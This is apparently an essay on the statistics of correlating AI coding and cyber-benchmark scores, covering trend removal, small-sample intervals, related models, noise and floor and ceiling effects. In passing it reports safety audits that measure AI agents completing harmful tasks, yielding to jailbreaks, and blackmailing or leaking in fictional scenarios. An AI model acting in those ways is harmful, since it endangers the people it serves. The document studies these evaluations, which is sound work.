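A model's residual depends on the trend line used, and the estimated trend for cyber tasks has changed. In November 2025, AISI estimated that the length of cyber task that models could complete was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026, its estimate was 4.7 months. Over eight months, the first rate doubles the task length and the second more than triples it, so a model that falls on the newer trend line can be far above the older one. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends.

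Percentage scores have a further problem, because they can't go below 0 or above 100. A benchmark's scores often rise slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again as they approach the maximum. Suppose that scores on two tests both follow the same S-shaped path over nine evenly spaced dates: 2, 5, 12, 27, 50, 73, 88, 95 and 98. The best straight line runs from −7 to 107. It explains 96% of the variance, but the scores on both tests still differ from it in the same direction on the same dates, typically by 7.5 points.

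If each date has many models, scattered around the path with a standard deviation of 5 points, and the scatter on one test is unrelated to the scatter on the other, the date-adjusted correlation should be zero. Subtracting straight lines leaves a correlation of about 0.69, all of it from the shared bend.

The error can also make the correlation negative. If the coding scores cover the upper half of the path, from 50 to 98, and the cyber scores cover the lower half, from 2 to 50, the coding curve flattens as the cyber curve steepens. Without any scatter, the correlation between their residuals is −0.98. This could realistically happen when an older coding test is paired with a newer, harder hacking test.

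*The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* fitted curves to the best score so far on each of its five benchmarks. S-shaped curves fitted best for three, although the margin was large only for GPQA Diamond. The paper still removed the trend with straight lines, so shared curvature may account for some of the remaining 0.71. Zhu also used straight lines and reports not having tried S-shaped curves. A more flexible curve would reduce the problem, but with only a handful of models it can follow individual scores so closely that it removes real differences along with the trend.

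### Changes from one model to the next

Another method, called differencing, avoids fitting a curve. The analyst subtracts each model's score from the next model's and correlates the changes. In the table of four models, coding scores change by +24, −6 and +24, and cyber scores by +10, 0 and +30. The correlation between the changes is 0.76. A steady trend adds the same 12 points to every change, and adding a constant does not change a correlation.

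Differencing also deals with random walks, which straight-line adjustment does not. It cut Granger and Newbold's false-positive rate from 76% to 8%.

Correlating the changes in scores between releases works less well when the gaps between releases vary. If both scores rise by 20 points a year, a model released one month after its predecessor gains about 2 points on each test, and one released nine months later gains 15. Long gaps then go with large gains on both tests, so the time trend still affects the correlation. The analyst can remove this effect by regressing the changes on the length of the gap.

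Measurement noise is harder to deal with. A change contains the noise from two scores, so its noise variance is double that of a single score, while the real differences between successive changes are usually much smaller than the real differences across a whole table. Noise pulls a correlation towards zero:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of *x* × reliability of *y*)

Reliability is the share of a measure's variance that is real. With one attempt per task, chance alone can give a score of around 50% a standard deviation of up to 7.9 points on a 40-task hacking benchmark and 2.2 points on a 500-task coding benchmark. The table below uses those upper limits, and assumes a true correlation of 0.80 in every row:

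| What the analyst correlates | Real standard deviation (points) | Coding noise | Cyber noise | Observed correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scores as published | 20 | 2.2 | 7.9 | 0.74 |
| Residuals after removing date | 8.9 | 2.2 | 7.9 | 0.58 |
| Changes between models | 5 | 3.2 | 11.2 | 0.28 |

The middle row shows the case where date explains 80% of the real variance. A close connection could therefore produce an observed correlation of only 0.28 between changes. The noise is smaller when models reliably pass some tasks and reliably fail others, and repeated attempts reduce it further.

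Changes in the test add to the noise. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026), an audit of eight cybersecurity benchmarks, gives the example of SecBench. Its creators report 47,910 questions but have released only 3,000, and the audit could use only the 661 that were multiple-choice and in English. If one model were scored on the full set and its successor on the 661, the difference between their scores would reflect both progress and the change of questions. SecBench tests security knowledge more than hacking, but the same problem can affect any benchmark that exists in several versions.

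### Models released in the same quarter

An analyst can also compare only models of about the same age by sorting them by quarter, subtracting the quarter's average from each score, and correlating what remains across all the quarters. The trend can have any shape, because the result doesn't depend on how the averages change from one quarter to the next. If scores rise by 20 points a year with a scatter of 10, the trend accounts for only 2% of the variance within a quarter, compared with 25% within a year.

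Comparing models only within the same quarter leaves less data. A quarter with one model contributes no comparisons and a quarter with two contributes one, so twelve models spread evenly over six quarters give only six independent comparisons.

Longer periods include more models but also more of the time trend. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* compares seven models released between March 2023 and March 2024 with seven released between April and September 2024. The first principal component explained 92% of the variance in the earlier group and 77% in the later one. The paper attributes the fall to real specialisation, arguing that there is almost no trend within six months. But the earlier period lasted thirteen months, and scores on these benchmarks were rising by 9 to 34 points a year, so the trend may have raised the 92% figure.

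*CyberGym* (2025) offers one suggestive comparison for hacking. It tests whether a model can trigger known vulnerabilities in real software from a description. The eleven models in its main comparison came out within about a year of one another. Three of them had extra training for SWE-bench tasks and did well on those, but none of the three solved more than 2.0% of the CyberGym tasks.

Those three models show that a high coding score does not always come with a high cyber score. They are weaker evidence about the byproduct claim, because all three are fairly small models tuned for one type of coding task in one harness. Such tuning may raise a benchmark score without much improving the broader skills that hacking requires.

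### Whether the adjustment removes too much

The main objection to all these methods is that they discard the evidence that matters. The general improvements that Anthropic credits for Mythos Preview's hacking skills came over time, so removing the effect of date also removes much of their effect. Zhu accepts that the part associated with date "contains real progress", and that release date is a proxy for everything that comes with newer models.

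How much this matters depends on how the skills are connected. In the earlier example where coding skill produced hacking skill, date affected hacking only through coding, and the two skills correlated at 0.95. Adjusting for date lowers the correlation to 0.81. A correlation remains because models released at the same time still differ in coding skill, and those differences affect their hacking skill.

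The correlation can also disappear. Suppose one general ability drives both scores, and every developer's models reach the same level of it at the same time. Models of the same age then differ only in quirks that affect one test or the other. If date explains 80% of the variance in each score, the raw correlation is 0.80 and the adjusted correlation is 0, even though all the progress in hacking came from general improvement. Training the two skills separately, at a steady pace, would produce the same figures.

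Some analysts go further and remove general ability. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* subtracts the first principal component from its five benchmarks and finds that seven of the ten remaining correlations are negative, with a mean of −0.24. The paper interprets this as a trade-off between skills, but the subtraction alone can produce negative correlations. When the five weights are nearly equal, what is left of each model's scores must add up to about zero, so a high remainder on one benchmark requires low ones elsewhere. If the remainders vary equally on every benchmark, their mean correlation must be about −0.25 whatever the models are like. With only two scores, subtracting each model's average leaves a correlation of exactly −1. An analyst should therefore not adjust coding and cyber scores for an index built from those same scores.

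The adjusted correlation measures whether models that are better at coding than others released around the same time are also better at hacking. Someone deciding whether an unusually high coding score is a warning about a particular new model needs that figure. Neither an adjusted correlation near zero nor the raw correlation can show whether general progress produced the rise in hacking skill.

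## How little a handful of models can show

Removing the time trend makes a correlation more informative but harder to estimate. Scores from eight models give only a rough estimate of the raw correlation and almost no information about the date-adjusted one.

### Fisher's interval

A correlation of 0.90 has little room to rise and plenty of room to fall, so its margin of error is lopsided. The statistician Ronald Fisher found a scale on which the error is roughly symmetrical:

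z = ½ ln[(1 + r)/(1 − r)]

On this scale the standard error (the typical size of the sampling error) is 1/√(n − 3) for *n* models. To get a 95% interval, the analyst adds and subtracts 1.96 standard errors from *z*, then converts both ends back into correlations.

For a raw correlation of 0.90 from eight models, Fisher's *z* is 1.47 and its standard error is 1/√5, or 0.45. The 95% interval for *z* runs from 0.60 to 2.35, which corresponds to correlations from 0.53 to 0.98. Adjusting for date increases the standard error as much as losing one model would, to 1/√(n − 4). A date-adjusted correlation of 0.50 from the same eight models therefore has an interval from −0.41 to 0.91, so the true correlation could be moderately negative or strongly positive.

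| Models | 95% interval for a raw correlation of 0.90 | 95% interval for a date-adjusted correlation of 0.50 |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.53 to 0.98 | −0.41 to 0.91 |
| 12 | 0.67 to 0.97 | −0.14 to 0.85 |
| 20 | 0.76 to 0.96 | 0.06 to 0.78 |
| 40 | 0.82 to 0.95 | 0.22 to 0.70 |

The time trend alone can produce a raw correlation of 0.80, as in the earlier example, so zero is the wrong comparison for the raw intervals. None of them comes near zero, but the first three all contain 0.80. The date-adjusted correlation should be compared with zero, and the interval around an estimate of 0.50 excludes zero only when there are at least 17 models.

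Researchers get intervals this wide whenever they compute them for small sets of models. *The Metacognitive Probe* (2026), which tests how well models' confidence matches their answers, reports a rank correlation of 0.643 with MMLU across eight models, with an interval from −0.11 to 0.93. The paper makes no claim based on this correlation. *SlopBench* (2026), a benchmark of repetitive AI writing, recommends having about 46 models before interpreting a correlation with its score. With that many models, Fisher's formula gives a margin of about ±0.3 around a correlation of zero.

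Fisher's formula assumes that the models are independent draws from a population in which both scores are roughly normally distributed. A bootstrap avoids the normality assumption by redrawing the models at random many times, allowing repeats, and recomputing the correlation each time. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) does this for 14 models and gets an interval of 0.04 to 0.93 around a rank correlation of 0.59 between two reasoning benchmarks. Fisher's formula would give 0.08 to 0.85. But redrawing the models one at a time still assumes that they are independent, which is not true of successive AI models.

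### Two correlations that vanished

The best evidence that small panels of models mislead comes from tests of whether AI agents behave safely. In a July 2026 audit, *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues asked whether four safety benchmarks rank models in the same order. They ran each benchmark's official code on up to 22 models from nine developers, all released in 2024 or 2025, with one run per model.

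The two benchmarks that matter most here are R-Judge and AgentHarm. In R-Judge, a model reads 571 records of what an AI agent did and labels each safe or unsafe. One of its scores, specificity, is the share of safe records that the model labels safe. AgentHarm gives a model 44 harmful multi-step tasks, and the model's safety score is higher the less of them it completes.

Across the first seven models, the rank correlation between R-Judge specificity and AgentHarm safety was −0.64. Wang and colleagues took this for a trade-off between recognising harmless behaviour and refusing harmful tasks. With 18 models, the correlation was 0.02. They also drew random sets of seven from the 18, and a quarter of the sets had a correlation of at least 0.5 in either direction, which is about as often as would happen with two unrelated scores.

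Fisher's interval for a correlation of −0.64 on seven models runs from −0.94 to 0.22, which is wide enough to have served as a warning. The interval would have failed in the audit's other case, where the correlation between R-Judge specificity and MMLU was 0.85 on the first nine models and 0.16 on 20. The interval for 0.85 on nine models is 0.43 to 0.97, which excludes 0.16. The formula accounts only for chance variation in random samples, and the first nine models weren't chosen at random. People also tend to notice a correlation because it is unusually high, and such a correlation is more likely to fall than to rise when new models are added.

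Noisy scores are an unlikely explanation for either collapse, because when Wang and colleagues randomly split the items of each of these tests in half, the two halves ranked the models almost identically. The set of models, however, had changed in both cases.

Even 20 models can be too few. Across 21 models, the audit found a correlation of −0.44 between general knowledge and avoiding blackmail or leaks in fictional scenarios. The correlation weakened to −0.16 when Wang and colleagues extended the panel to 40 models, though the interval for the change includes zero. They planned each extension after seeing earlier results and call all their analyses exploratory. This weakens any positive finding in the audit more than the two reversals.

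Including more models reduces chance error but does not correct a biased selection of models. In *BenchScope*, Sha and Zhao (2026) compared scores on MATH, a set of mathematics problems, and MuSR, a reasoning test. The correlation was −0.64 in a curated set of 188 models and about 0.50 across all 4,576 models on the leaderboard. The Fisher interval for the smaller set, −0.72 to −0.55, is narrow but far from 0.50. Sha and Zhao attribute the reversal to differences in model size.

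### Models with a common lineage

Developers reuse training data, software and methods from one model to the next, and often release several sizes of a model on the same day. Rows from the same developer therefore partly repeat each other.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong. Across 349 models on one leaderboard of multiple-choice questions, pairs did so 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random guessing. Pairs from the same company or with the same base architecture agreed more often than other pairs. On a second leaderboard, two Llama models from Meta, one apparently built on the other, gave the same wrong answer to 97% of the questions they both got wrong.

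A company's name is an imperfect guide to which models are related. In the same data, when a Google model and a model from the company Writer were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 99.87% of the time, although Kim and colleagues know of no publicly stated relationship between them. More accurate models also made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different companies. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found that forecasting errors were also correlated across companies, at 0.74 to 0.82 for models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 568 questions. It suggests overlapping training data as one cause.

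These studies look at answers to individual questions. Two models can share many mistakes without both being above the trend on coding and on hacking. The studies are therefore evidence of common causes, but they don't measure how much those causes distort a correlation across model generations.

Survey statisticians have a formula for the loss of information. If a sample consists of groups with *m* members each, and members of a group correlate at ρ, the effective number of observations is

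n_eff = n / [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) applies the effective-sample-size correction to test prompts written from common templates. With groups of 25 prompts and a within-group correlation, ρ, of only 0.1, the effective number of prompts is 29% of the actual number. When correlating two scores across models, related models reduce the effective sample size only if they resemble each other on both scores. If the scores are otherwise unrelated, ρ is therefore the product of the within-group correlations for the two scores.

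If 16 models come from four developers, four from each, and models from the same developer correlate at 0.8 on both coding and hacking, then ρ is 0.64, the divisor is 2.92, and the 16 models carry about as much information as 5.5 independent ones. A raw correlation of 0.90 would have an interval of 0.73 to 0.97 if all 16 were independent, but with 5.5 the interval is roughly 0.22 to 0.99. Putting an effective number into Fisher's formula is only an approximation, but it shows roughly how much the interval widens.

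One way to limit distortion from closely related models is to keep only one per family. *The Evaluation Blind Spot* (2026) grouped 148 leading models into 96 families by name and kept the best of each. Its estimate of how many separate dimensions the benchmarks measure fell only from 4.80 to 4.33, so close relatives had not distorted that result much. That still left 96 models, but doing the same to a table of eight might leave only three or four.

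A leave-one-developer-out check recomputes the correlation with each developer's models removed in turn. In the audit, the correlation between R-Judge and AgentHarm was 0.02 with all the models included, and ranged from −0.22 to 0.39 when one developer's models were removed. The range shows how much the result depends on any one developer. It isn't a confidence interval, and it can be misleadingly narrow when all the developers share a bias, such as one from similar training data.

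Analysts can get an interval by bootstrapping whole developers instead of single models. The audit did this for its strongest result, a correlation of 0.72 between AgentHarm and a test of resistance to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's refusals), after adjusting for general knowledge. Treating the 19 models as independent would give an interval of about 0.38 to 0.89, while resampling the eight developers gave 0.17 to 0.97. The wider interval still excludes zero, which is not very surprising because both tests measure whether a model complies with harmful requests.

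Methods that rely on groups also need many of them. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values in language models, cites about 50 groups as the usual minimum. It warns that with 11 to 20 groups, a test with a nominal false-positive rate of 5% has an actual rate of 8% to 12%. Tables of hacking scores cover far fewer than 50 developers.

### How linguists handle related languages

Linguists face the same difficulty, which they call Galton's problem. Spanish and Portuguese share many features because both descend from Latin, so they aren't two independent pieces of evidence about how languages work. *Computational Typology* (Jäger, 2026) examines two claims about languages and reaches opposite verdicts on them.

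The first claim is that languages with more speakers have more distinct sounds. Across 1,182 languages, the correlation is 0.39 if each language is treated as independent, with an interval of 0.34 to 0.44. Jäger then splits each language's values into a part shared with its family and a part specific to that language, and estimates a separate correlation for each. The correlation is 0.58 between families and −0.07 within them. If a larger population led to more sounds, the effect should also appear among related languages, so Jäger concludes that some third factor, probably connected with geography and historical accident, produced the overall correlation.

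The second claim is that languages that favour suffixes tend to put words like "in" and "on" after the noun, and languages that favour prefixes tend to put them before it. The correlation is 0.79 across 422 languages and about 0.7 between families. Within families, the simple family model gave an interval from −0.67 to 0.98, too wide to show whether the correlation was positive or negative. Jäger then added a family tree of the world's languages, so that close relatives counted as more alike than distant ones. With the tree included, the correlation between changes in the two features was 0.35, with an interval of 0.07 to 0.62. The link appears both between and within families, and Jäger accepts it as real.

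The same model carries over to AI, with developers in place of families:

score = overall mean + developer's part + model's own part

If developers whose models were strong at coding also had models that were strong at hacking, but the two skills were uncorrelated among models from the same developer after adjusting for date, the most likely cause would be a difference between companies, such as budget or staff. A correlation among models from the same developer would fit the byproduct claim better, but wouldn't prove it.

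*AI Cartography* (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) fits a model of this general kind to more than 4,000 entries on a public leaderboard. Many of the entries are modified copies of a few base models, and the researchers warn that this "inflates precision". The contributor's identity accounted for about 9% of the variance relevant to rankings, more than the entry's architecture did. That 9% includes differences in documentation and availability as well as in how contributors train their models.

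The method needs more data than a handful of AI models can provide. Even with 422 languages, Jäger's simple family model left the second within-family correlation uncertain. In the audit, the correlation between general knowledge and avoiding blackmail or leaks was 0.59 within OpenAI's eight models and −1.00 within Mistral's four. Two random rankings of four models are exact opposites one time in 24, so the perfect negative correlation is weak evidence about Mistral.

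### Noise, and the risk of correcting for it

Errors in the scores add to the uncertainty. If a model solves half of a 40-task benchmark, the standard error of its score is about 8 points, so a second model with independent errors must score about 22 points higher for the difference to be statistically significant at the 95% level. When both models take the same tasks, they share some of this error, because a hard selection of tasks lowers both scores, so the gap needed is somewhat smaller.

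Noise of this size matters most when the models are close together. The eight models that Zhang and colleagues tested on Cybench average between 7% and 26% with partial credit for partly solved tasks, and the standard deviation across models is about 7 percentage points. Under all-or-nothing scoring, a typical model at that level would have a standard error of nearly 6 points, so noise would account for almost two-thirds of the variance and reliability would be about 0.35. A true correlation of 0.80 with a perfectly measured coding score would then appear as 0.80 × √0.35, or 0.47. Partial credit reduces the noise, so this is a pessimistic case.

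An analyst can reverse the calculation by dividing the observed correlation by the square root of the reliabilities, but this works only if they know the reliabilities well. In the same example, an estimate of 0.20 instead of 0.35 would turn the observed 0.47 into 1.05, which is impossible for a correlation.

This happens with real data. In *Measured or Real?*, Li and Ni (2026) applied the correction to two measures of how hard a training image is for a model to learn, separately for 100 classes of about 500 images each. In 70 classes, the corrected correlation was above 1 or below −1. They recommend correcting only when both reliabilities are clearly above zero, and then dividing by the upper ends of the reliabilities' confidence intervals, which makes the correction smaller. An analyst with eight AI models has far less data than any one of those classes provided, and would do better to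 report the uncorrected correlation and the likely size of the noise.

Noise can also raise a correlation. Li and Ni found that the errors in their two measures correlated at 0.28 when both came from the same training run. Similarly, a connection that cuts off a model's long answers during testing would lower its coding and cyber scores together.

### One model that decides the result

When a table has only a few models, one of them can produce most of the correlation. Suppose seven models have unrelated coding and cyber scores, with a standard deviation of 5 points on each test, and an eighth scores 20 points above their average on both. Adding the eighth raises the Pearson correlation from 0 to 0.67, but the rank correlation only to 0.33, because ranking ignores how far ahead the eighth model is. Claude Mythos Preview, which is well ahead of the trend in hacking, could have this effect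 if it stands out as much in coding.

The standard check is to remove each model in turn and recalculate, as the AI Security Institute does for its estimate of how fast hacking ability grows. In the earlier table of four invented models, P to S, the date-adjusted correlation was 0.67. Without model R it is −1. Once a line has been fitted to only three models, the correlation could only have been 1 or −1. With four models other values are possible, so it was harder to see how little data the 0.67 was based on.

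### Gaps in the table

A correlation can include only models that have both scores, and the models that lack one are rarely a random selection. In the audit, some models had no AgentHarm score because the test required the ability to use software tools. Wang and colleagues' strongest result, the jailbreak comparison, was missing scores for two of 21 models, so they tried every possible pair of values for them. The correlation stayed between 0.46 and 0.78, but for some pairs the interval from resampling developers included zero, which leaves the result in doubt.

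Benchmark comparisons often require only a few models to have scores on both benchmarks. Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.73 across pairs of benchmarks, and it accepted pairs that shared as few as five models. With five models, the confidence interval for a correlation of 0.73 is roughly −0.43 to 0.98. The median over many pairs is much more reliable than the correlation for one pair with so few models.

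Some scores are missing because developers choose what to publish, and the effect on the correlation depends on how they choose. Suppose that coding and cyber scores are otherwise unrelated after adjusting for date. If developers publish nothing about models that fall below the trend on both tests, the published scores will correlate at about −0.30, because a model below the trend on one test appears only if it is above it on the other. If developers instead publish everything but give half of their models a carefully tuned harness that raises their score on each test by one standard deviation, the scores will correlate at 0.20. Nobody outside the companies can tell which effect is larger.

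Testing every model independently under one protocol removes much of this problem. When Wang and colleagues measured MMLU scores themselves instead of using developers' figures, MMLU's weight in the main component of their scores rose from 0.42 to 0.74.

### Picking the strongest pair

An analyst also has many correlations to choose from. With eight models and no real link between two benchmarks, their date-adjusted correlation exceeds 0.75 about one time in 40. Epoch AI's Cyber ECI draws on about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks, and pairing each with four coding benchmarks gives 60 correlations. If the pairs were independent, the chance that at least one exceeded 0.75 would be 78%. The true chance is lower because some pairs share a benchmark, but at least one high correlation is still likely.

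Analysts can also choose among several scores within one benchmark. Wang and colleagues calculated three correlations between R-Judge and MMLU from the same 20 models' answers: 0.76 with R-Judge's official score, 0.71 with equal weight for safe and unsafe records, and 0.16 with specificity. An analyst who wants a coefficient to count as evidence should therefore name the benchmarks, the scoring rule and the models before computing it, or report every combination tried.

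## How floors on hard tasks and ceilings on easy ones distort a correlation

More models would narrow these intervals, but floor and ceiling effects would remain even with hundreds of models and no noise. These effects can lower the correlation between two tests even when both measure the same skill, because a benchmark separates models only when its tasks are about as hard as the models can manage.

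### The curve from ability to score

Test designers usually relate ability to results with a logistic curve:

P = 1 / [1 + e^(−a(θ − b))]

Here P is the chance that a model solves a task, θ is the model's ability and *b* is the task's difficulty, on the same scale as ability. *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (2025) explains that the difficulty is the ability at which P is 50%. The slope *a* sets how quickly P rises with ability around that point. If all tasks in a test are equally difficult, a model's expected score is P.

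The curve is steep in the middle and nearly flat at both ends. With a slope of 1.5, a model that improves from half a unit below the difficulty to half a unit above it goes from 32% to 68%. The same one-unit improvement from four units above the difficulty to five adds only 0.2 percentage points.

Real benchmarks mix tasks of different difficulty, so their scores average many such curves. Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty* that two models that differ only on hard questions can therefore nearly tie on a benchmark with few hard questions and be far apart on one with more.

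### Six models and three tests

Suppose six models have abilities from 0 to 5. They take an easy CTF test of difficulty 0, a coding test of difficulty 2.5 and a hard CTF test of difficulty 5, all with a slope of 1.5. These are their expected scores:

| Ability | Easy CTF score (%) | Coding score (%) | Hard CTF score (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50.0 | 2.3 | 0.1 |
| 1 | 81.8 | 9.5 | 0.2 |
| 2 | 95.3 | 32.1 | 1.1 |
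| 3 | 98.9 | 67.9 | 4.7 |
| 4 | 99.8 | 90.5 | 18.2 |
| 5 | 99.9 | 97.7 | 50.0 |

All three tests measure the same ability without error and rank the models in the same order. Yet the Pearson correlation is only 0.78 between coding and each CTF test, and 0.46 between the two CTF tests. The three strongest models score within about one point of each other on the easy CTF test, as do the three weakest on the hard one. Most of the variation in the easy scores therefore comes from the weak models, and most of the variation in the hard scores comes from the strong ones.

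The coding test correlates better with each hacking test than the two hacking tests do with each other, because its difficulty lies between theirs. An analyst who saw only the coefficients might wrongly conclude that hacking consists of two separate skills, each more closely related to coding than to the other. A third hacking test with a difficulty of 2.5 would correlate with coding at 1. One cyber benchmark may correlate more strongly with coding than another does because its difficulty is closer to the coding benchmark's.

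Single tasks have the same limitation. *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (2025) notes that the highest possible correlation between a task's results and the total score is lower when the share of correct answers on that task is far from 50%. The correlation between two tasks is also limited. If five of ten models solve one task and only one solves another, the results can correlate at 0.33 at most.

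Rank correlation seems to avoid the problem, since it ignores how far apart the scores are and equals 1 for every pair of columns in the table. But a real test has a limited number of tasks, so close scores become ties. With 20 tasks per test and each expected score rounded to a whole task, the six models solve:

- 10, 16, 19, 20, 20 and 20 tasks on the easy CTF test
- 0, 2, 6, 14, 18 and 20 on the coding test
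- 0, 0, 0, 1, 4 and 10 on the hard CTF test

Tied models share the average of their positions. The rank correlation is now 0.94 between coding and either CTF test, and 0.87 between the two CTF tests.

The loss is greater if the analyst has only recent models. The four strongest score 19, 20, 20 and 20 on the easy test, and the rank correlation between these scores and coding is 0.77. The weakest of the four has a 95% chance of solving each easy task, so it gets all 20 right 38% of the time. In 29% of runs, all four get full marks by chance, and the correlation is undefined because the formula divides by zero.

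### When one release leaves the floor

A floor can also make a correlation look strong. Suppose six successive models score 38, 42, 44, 48, 50 and 78 on coding. On a hard hacking suite, the first five score 0 and the last scores 60. The Pearson correlation is 0.95. It would also be 0.95 if the last model had scored 5 instead of 60, because rescaling the cyber scores doesn't change the coefficient. With every other cyber score at zero, the correlation depends only on the coding scores, and it is high here because the last model's coding score is far above the others.

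The rank correlation is lower, at 0.65. Without the last model, neither coefficient can be calculated, because none of the other models solved a hacking task. All the table shows about the relation between the skills is that the first model to solve any hacking task was also the best at coding. That would happen one time in six if the skills were unrelated, and more often if newer models tend to be better at both.

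A test in Anthropic's system card for Mythos Preview comes close to this pattern. An earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, had turned flaws in the Firefox 147 browser into working exploits only twice in several hundred attempts. Anthropic then built a formal test from 50 groups of crashes, with five trials for each group. A trial scores 1 for full control, 0.5 for a controlled crash and 0 for no progress. Mythos Preview did far better than Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

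Nearly every successful run used the same two flaws. When Anthropic removed them, Mythos Preview was still ahead, but Sonnet 4.6 scored higher than before. After reading a few transcripts, Anthropic guessed that Sonnet 4.6 could recognise the two best flaws but not exploit them, and that it looked further when they were gone. A score near the floor can therefore depend on a detail of the task set as well as on the model's ability.

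### Floors in hacking tests

Cybench's first results are an example of a floor. The eight models scored between 5% and 17.5%, and the best solved only five more tasks than the worst. Three models tied at 7.5% and two at 10%.

Zhang and colleagues chose tasks with human solve times of up to almost 25 hours, spread fairly evenly on a logarithmic scale. Without guidance, no model solved a task that took humans more than 11 minutes, although most attempts on the quicker tasks succeeded. All the differences between the models therefore came from the easiest tasks, and the harder ones contributed nothing to any correlation.

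How skilled a model must be to score above the floor depends on the test. In 2025, Anthropic entered Claude in seven cybersecurity competitions, most of them designed for humans. In March, Claude solved 19 of 20 tasks (95%) in a competition run by the training company HackTheBox, and 32 of 41 (78%) in PicoCTF, which is aimed at secondary schools. In April, it solved none in PlaidCTF or in the qualifier for the DEF CON contest, two of the hardest events. Its scores therefore ranged from 0% to 95% within about six weeks, depending on the competition. About 70% of the teams in PlaidCTF also solved nothing, though they almost certainly differed in skill.

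The company Irregular, which tests models for developers and governments, sorts its private hacking tasks into easy, medium and hard. Irregular's *Frontier Model Performance on Offensive-Security Tasks* reports steady improvement on the easy and medium tasks over 18 months. On the hard tasks, models scored near zero until mid-2025, then reached about 60% by late autumn. Hard-task scores would have shown no meaningful correlation with coding scores in June 2025, but could have shown a high one by December.

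The jump reflects more than a gain in the models' ability, because each point on Irregular's curves averages the most capable models available at the time, and the software around them also changed. Irregular attributes the rise to a combination of better reasoning, better training data and better tools. It doesn't say whether the training data included hacking exercises, which matters for the byproduct claim.

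### Ceilings in hacking tests

Cybench scores went from floor to ceiling in less than two years. According to Irregular, most models scored below 25% in late 2024, but the best model reached 82% in November 2025. In April 2026, Mythos Preview solved every task Anthropic gave it, in all ten trials of each.

These figures come from tests that were run and scored in different ways. Irregular's chart includes results on subsets of the tasks, and some older scores were lowered because the models may have seen the answers in training. Anthropic ran 35 of the 40 tasks, and it warns that its figures may differ from earlier ones because it found correct answers that the grading software had marked wrong. Such errors matter especially near the ceiling, where a few of them can account for the whole difference between two models.

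Anthropic now considers Cybench too easy to be informative about the most capable models. According to AI World, Anthropic had already called the benchmark saturated when it released Opus 4.6. Scores could still rise on CyberGym, a larger test on 1,507 known vulnerabilities, where Mythos Preview scored 83%, Opus 4.6 scored 67% and Sonnet 4.6 scored 65%. A table that used Cybench for its cyber column would hide most of the difference between these models.

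General benchmarks have the same problem. *Lost in Benchmarks?* (2025) estimated the difficulty of tasks in 11 of them and found that even the hardest tasks rarely exceeded 1.0 on its scale, while the strongest models had abilities well above 3.0. On a simple logistic curve with a slope of 1, a model whose ability is two units above a task's difficulty solves it 88% of the time.

In Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests*, David Slater of the security company Armadin says his firm's agents surpassed every public cyber benchmark within four weeks, using additional training and human expertise. Armadin sells AI-based attack testing, so it has a reason to promote its results. If his claim is true, high scores on these benchmarks can come from targeted work, without general progress in coding.

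### How to measure saturation

Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, call a benchmark saturated when the best models are statistically indistinguishable and their scores are close to the highest that the benchmark seems to allow. They call it stagnated when only the first condition holds.

Their index compares the gap between the best score, s₁, and the fifth-best, s₅, with the standard error of that gap:

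R = (s₁ − s₅) / SE

saturation index = e^(−R²)

The index is 1 when the five models tie and approaches 0 as their scores spread out. Akhtar and colleagues applied it to 60 text benchmarks and found that 29 had an index of at least 0.7, which they class as high or very high saturation. Older benchmarks and those with fewer tasks tended to be more saturated. Keeping the test questions private made no detectable difference to saturation, but only four of the 60 benchmarks had private questions.

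The count of 29 depends heavily on how Akhtar and colleagues calculate the standard error. To stop very large benchmarks from dominating, they use the square root of the number of tasks, so a benchmark with 500 tasks is treated as if it had about 22. If the five best models on such a benchmark range from 75% to 80%, the index is 0.85 (high saturation), but it would be 0.03 (low) with the actual number of tasks. When Akhtar and colleagues used the actual number, only 18.3% of the benchmarks stayed in the same one of five categories. The order of the benchmarks was much more stable, with a rank correlation of 0.92, so the index is better for comparing benchmarks than for counting how many are saturated.

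The index uses the best observed score as the maximum, so it can't distinguish a ceiling from a floor. Cybench's five best scores in 2024 were 17.5%, 12.5%, 10%, 10% and 7.5%, which give an index of 0.74. By the index alone, Cybench was highly saturated, although even the best model failed more than four-fifths of the tasks. Akhtar and colleagues would call that stagnation, but it affects a correlation in much the same way as saturation.

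### Coding tests with a hidden maximum

Faulty tasks can put the ceiling well below 100%. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of the 138 tasks, out of the benchmark's 500, that the company's o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each of the 138 tasks, and they found serious faults in 82 (59.4%). The most common fault was that the hidden tests required a detail missing from the problem report. In one task, the tests require a function called get_annotation, so a correct repair that uses any other name fails. Other tests check for extra features that are not in the report.

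If no model could pass those 82 tasks, the highest possible score would be 83.6%. The best published score had risen from 74.9% to 80.9% in the six months before the audit, so models may have had fewer than three points left to gain, rather than the 19 implied by a maximum of 100%.

A maximum score below 100% does not by itself lower a correlation. If a share *f* of the tasks is impossible for every model, each score becomes (1 − f) × P, and multiplying a whole column by the same number leaves the correlation unchanged. In the six-model example, the strongest coding score would fall from 97.7% to 81.7%, and the correlation with either CTF test would still be 0.78. But an analyst who sees a top score of 82% may wrongly assume that the test is far from its ceiling.

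Memorised answers change the correlation because they don't help every model equally. According to OpenAI, GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible. In one, the model's reasoning included memorised details from release notes describing the change that the hidden tests required. Those 31 tasks are worth 6.2 points, about as much as the best score had gained in six months. OpenAI also got models from Anthropic and Google to reproduce parts of the original fixes. Points gained this way depend on each developer's training data, so they add differences to the coding scores that don't reflect coding skill.

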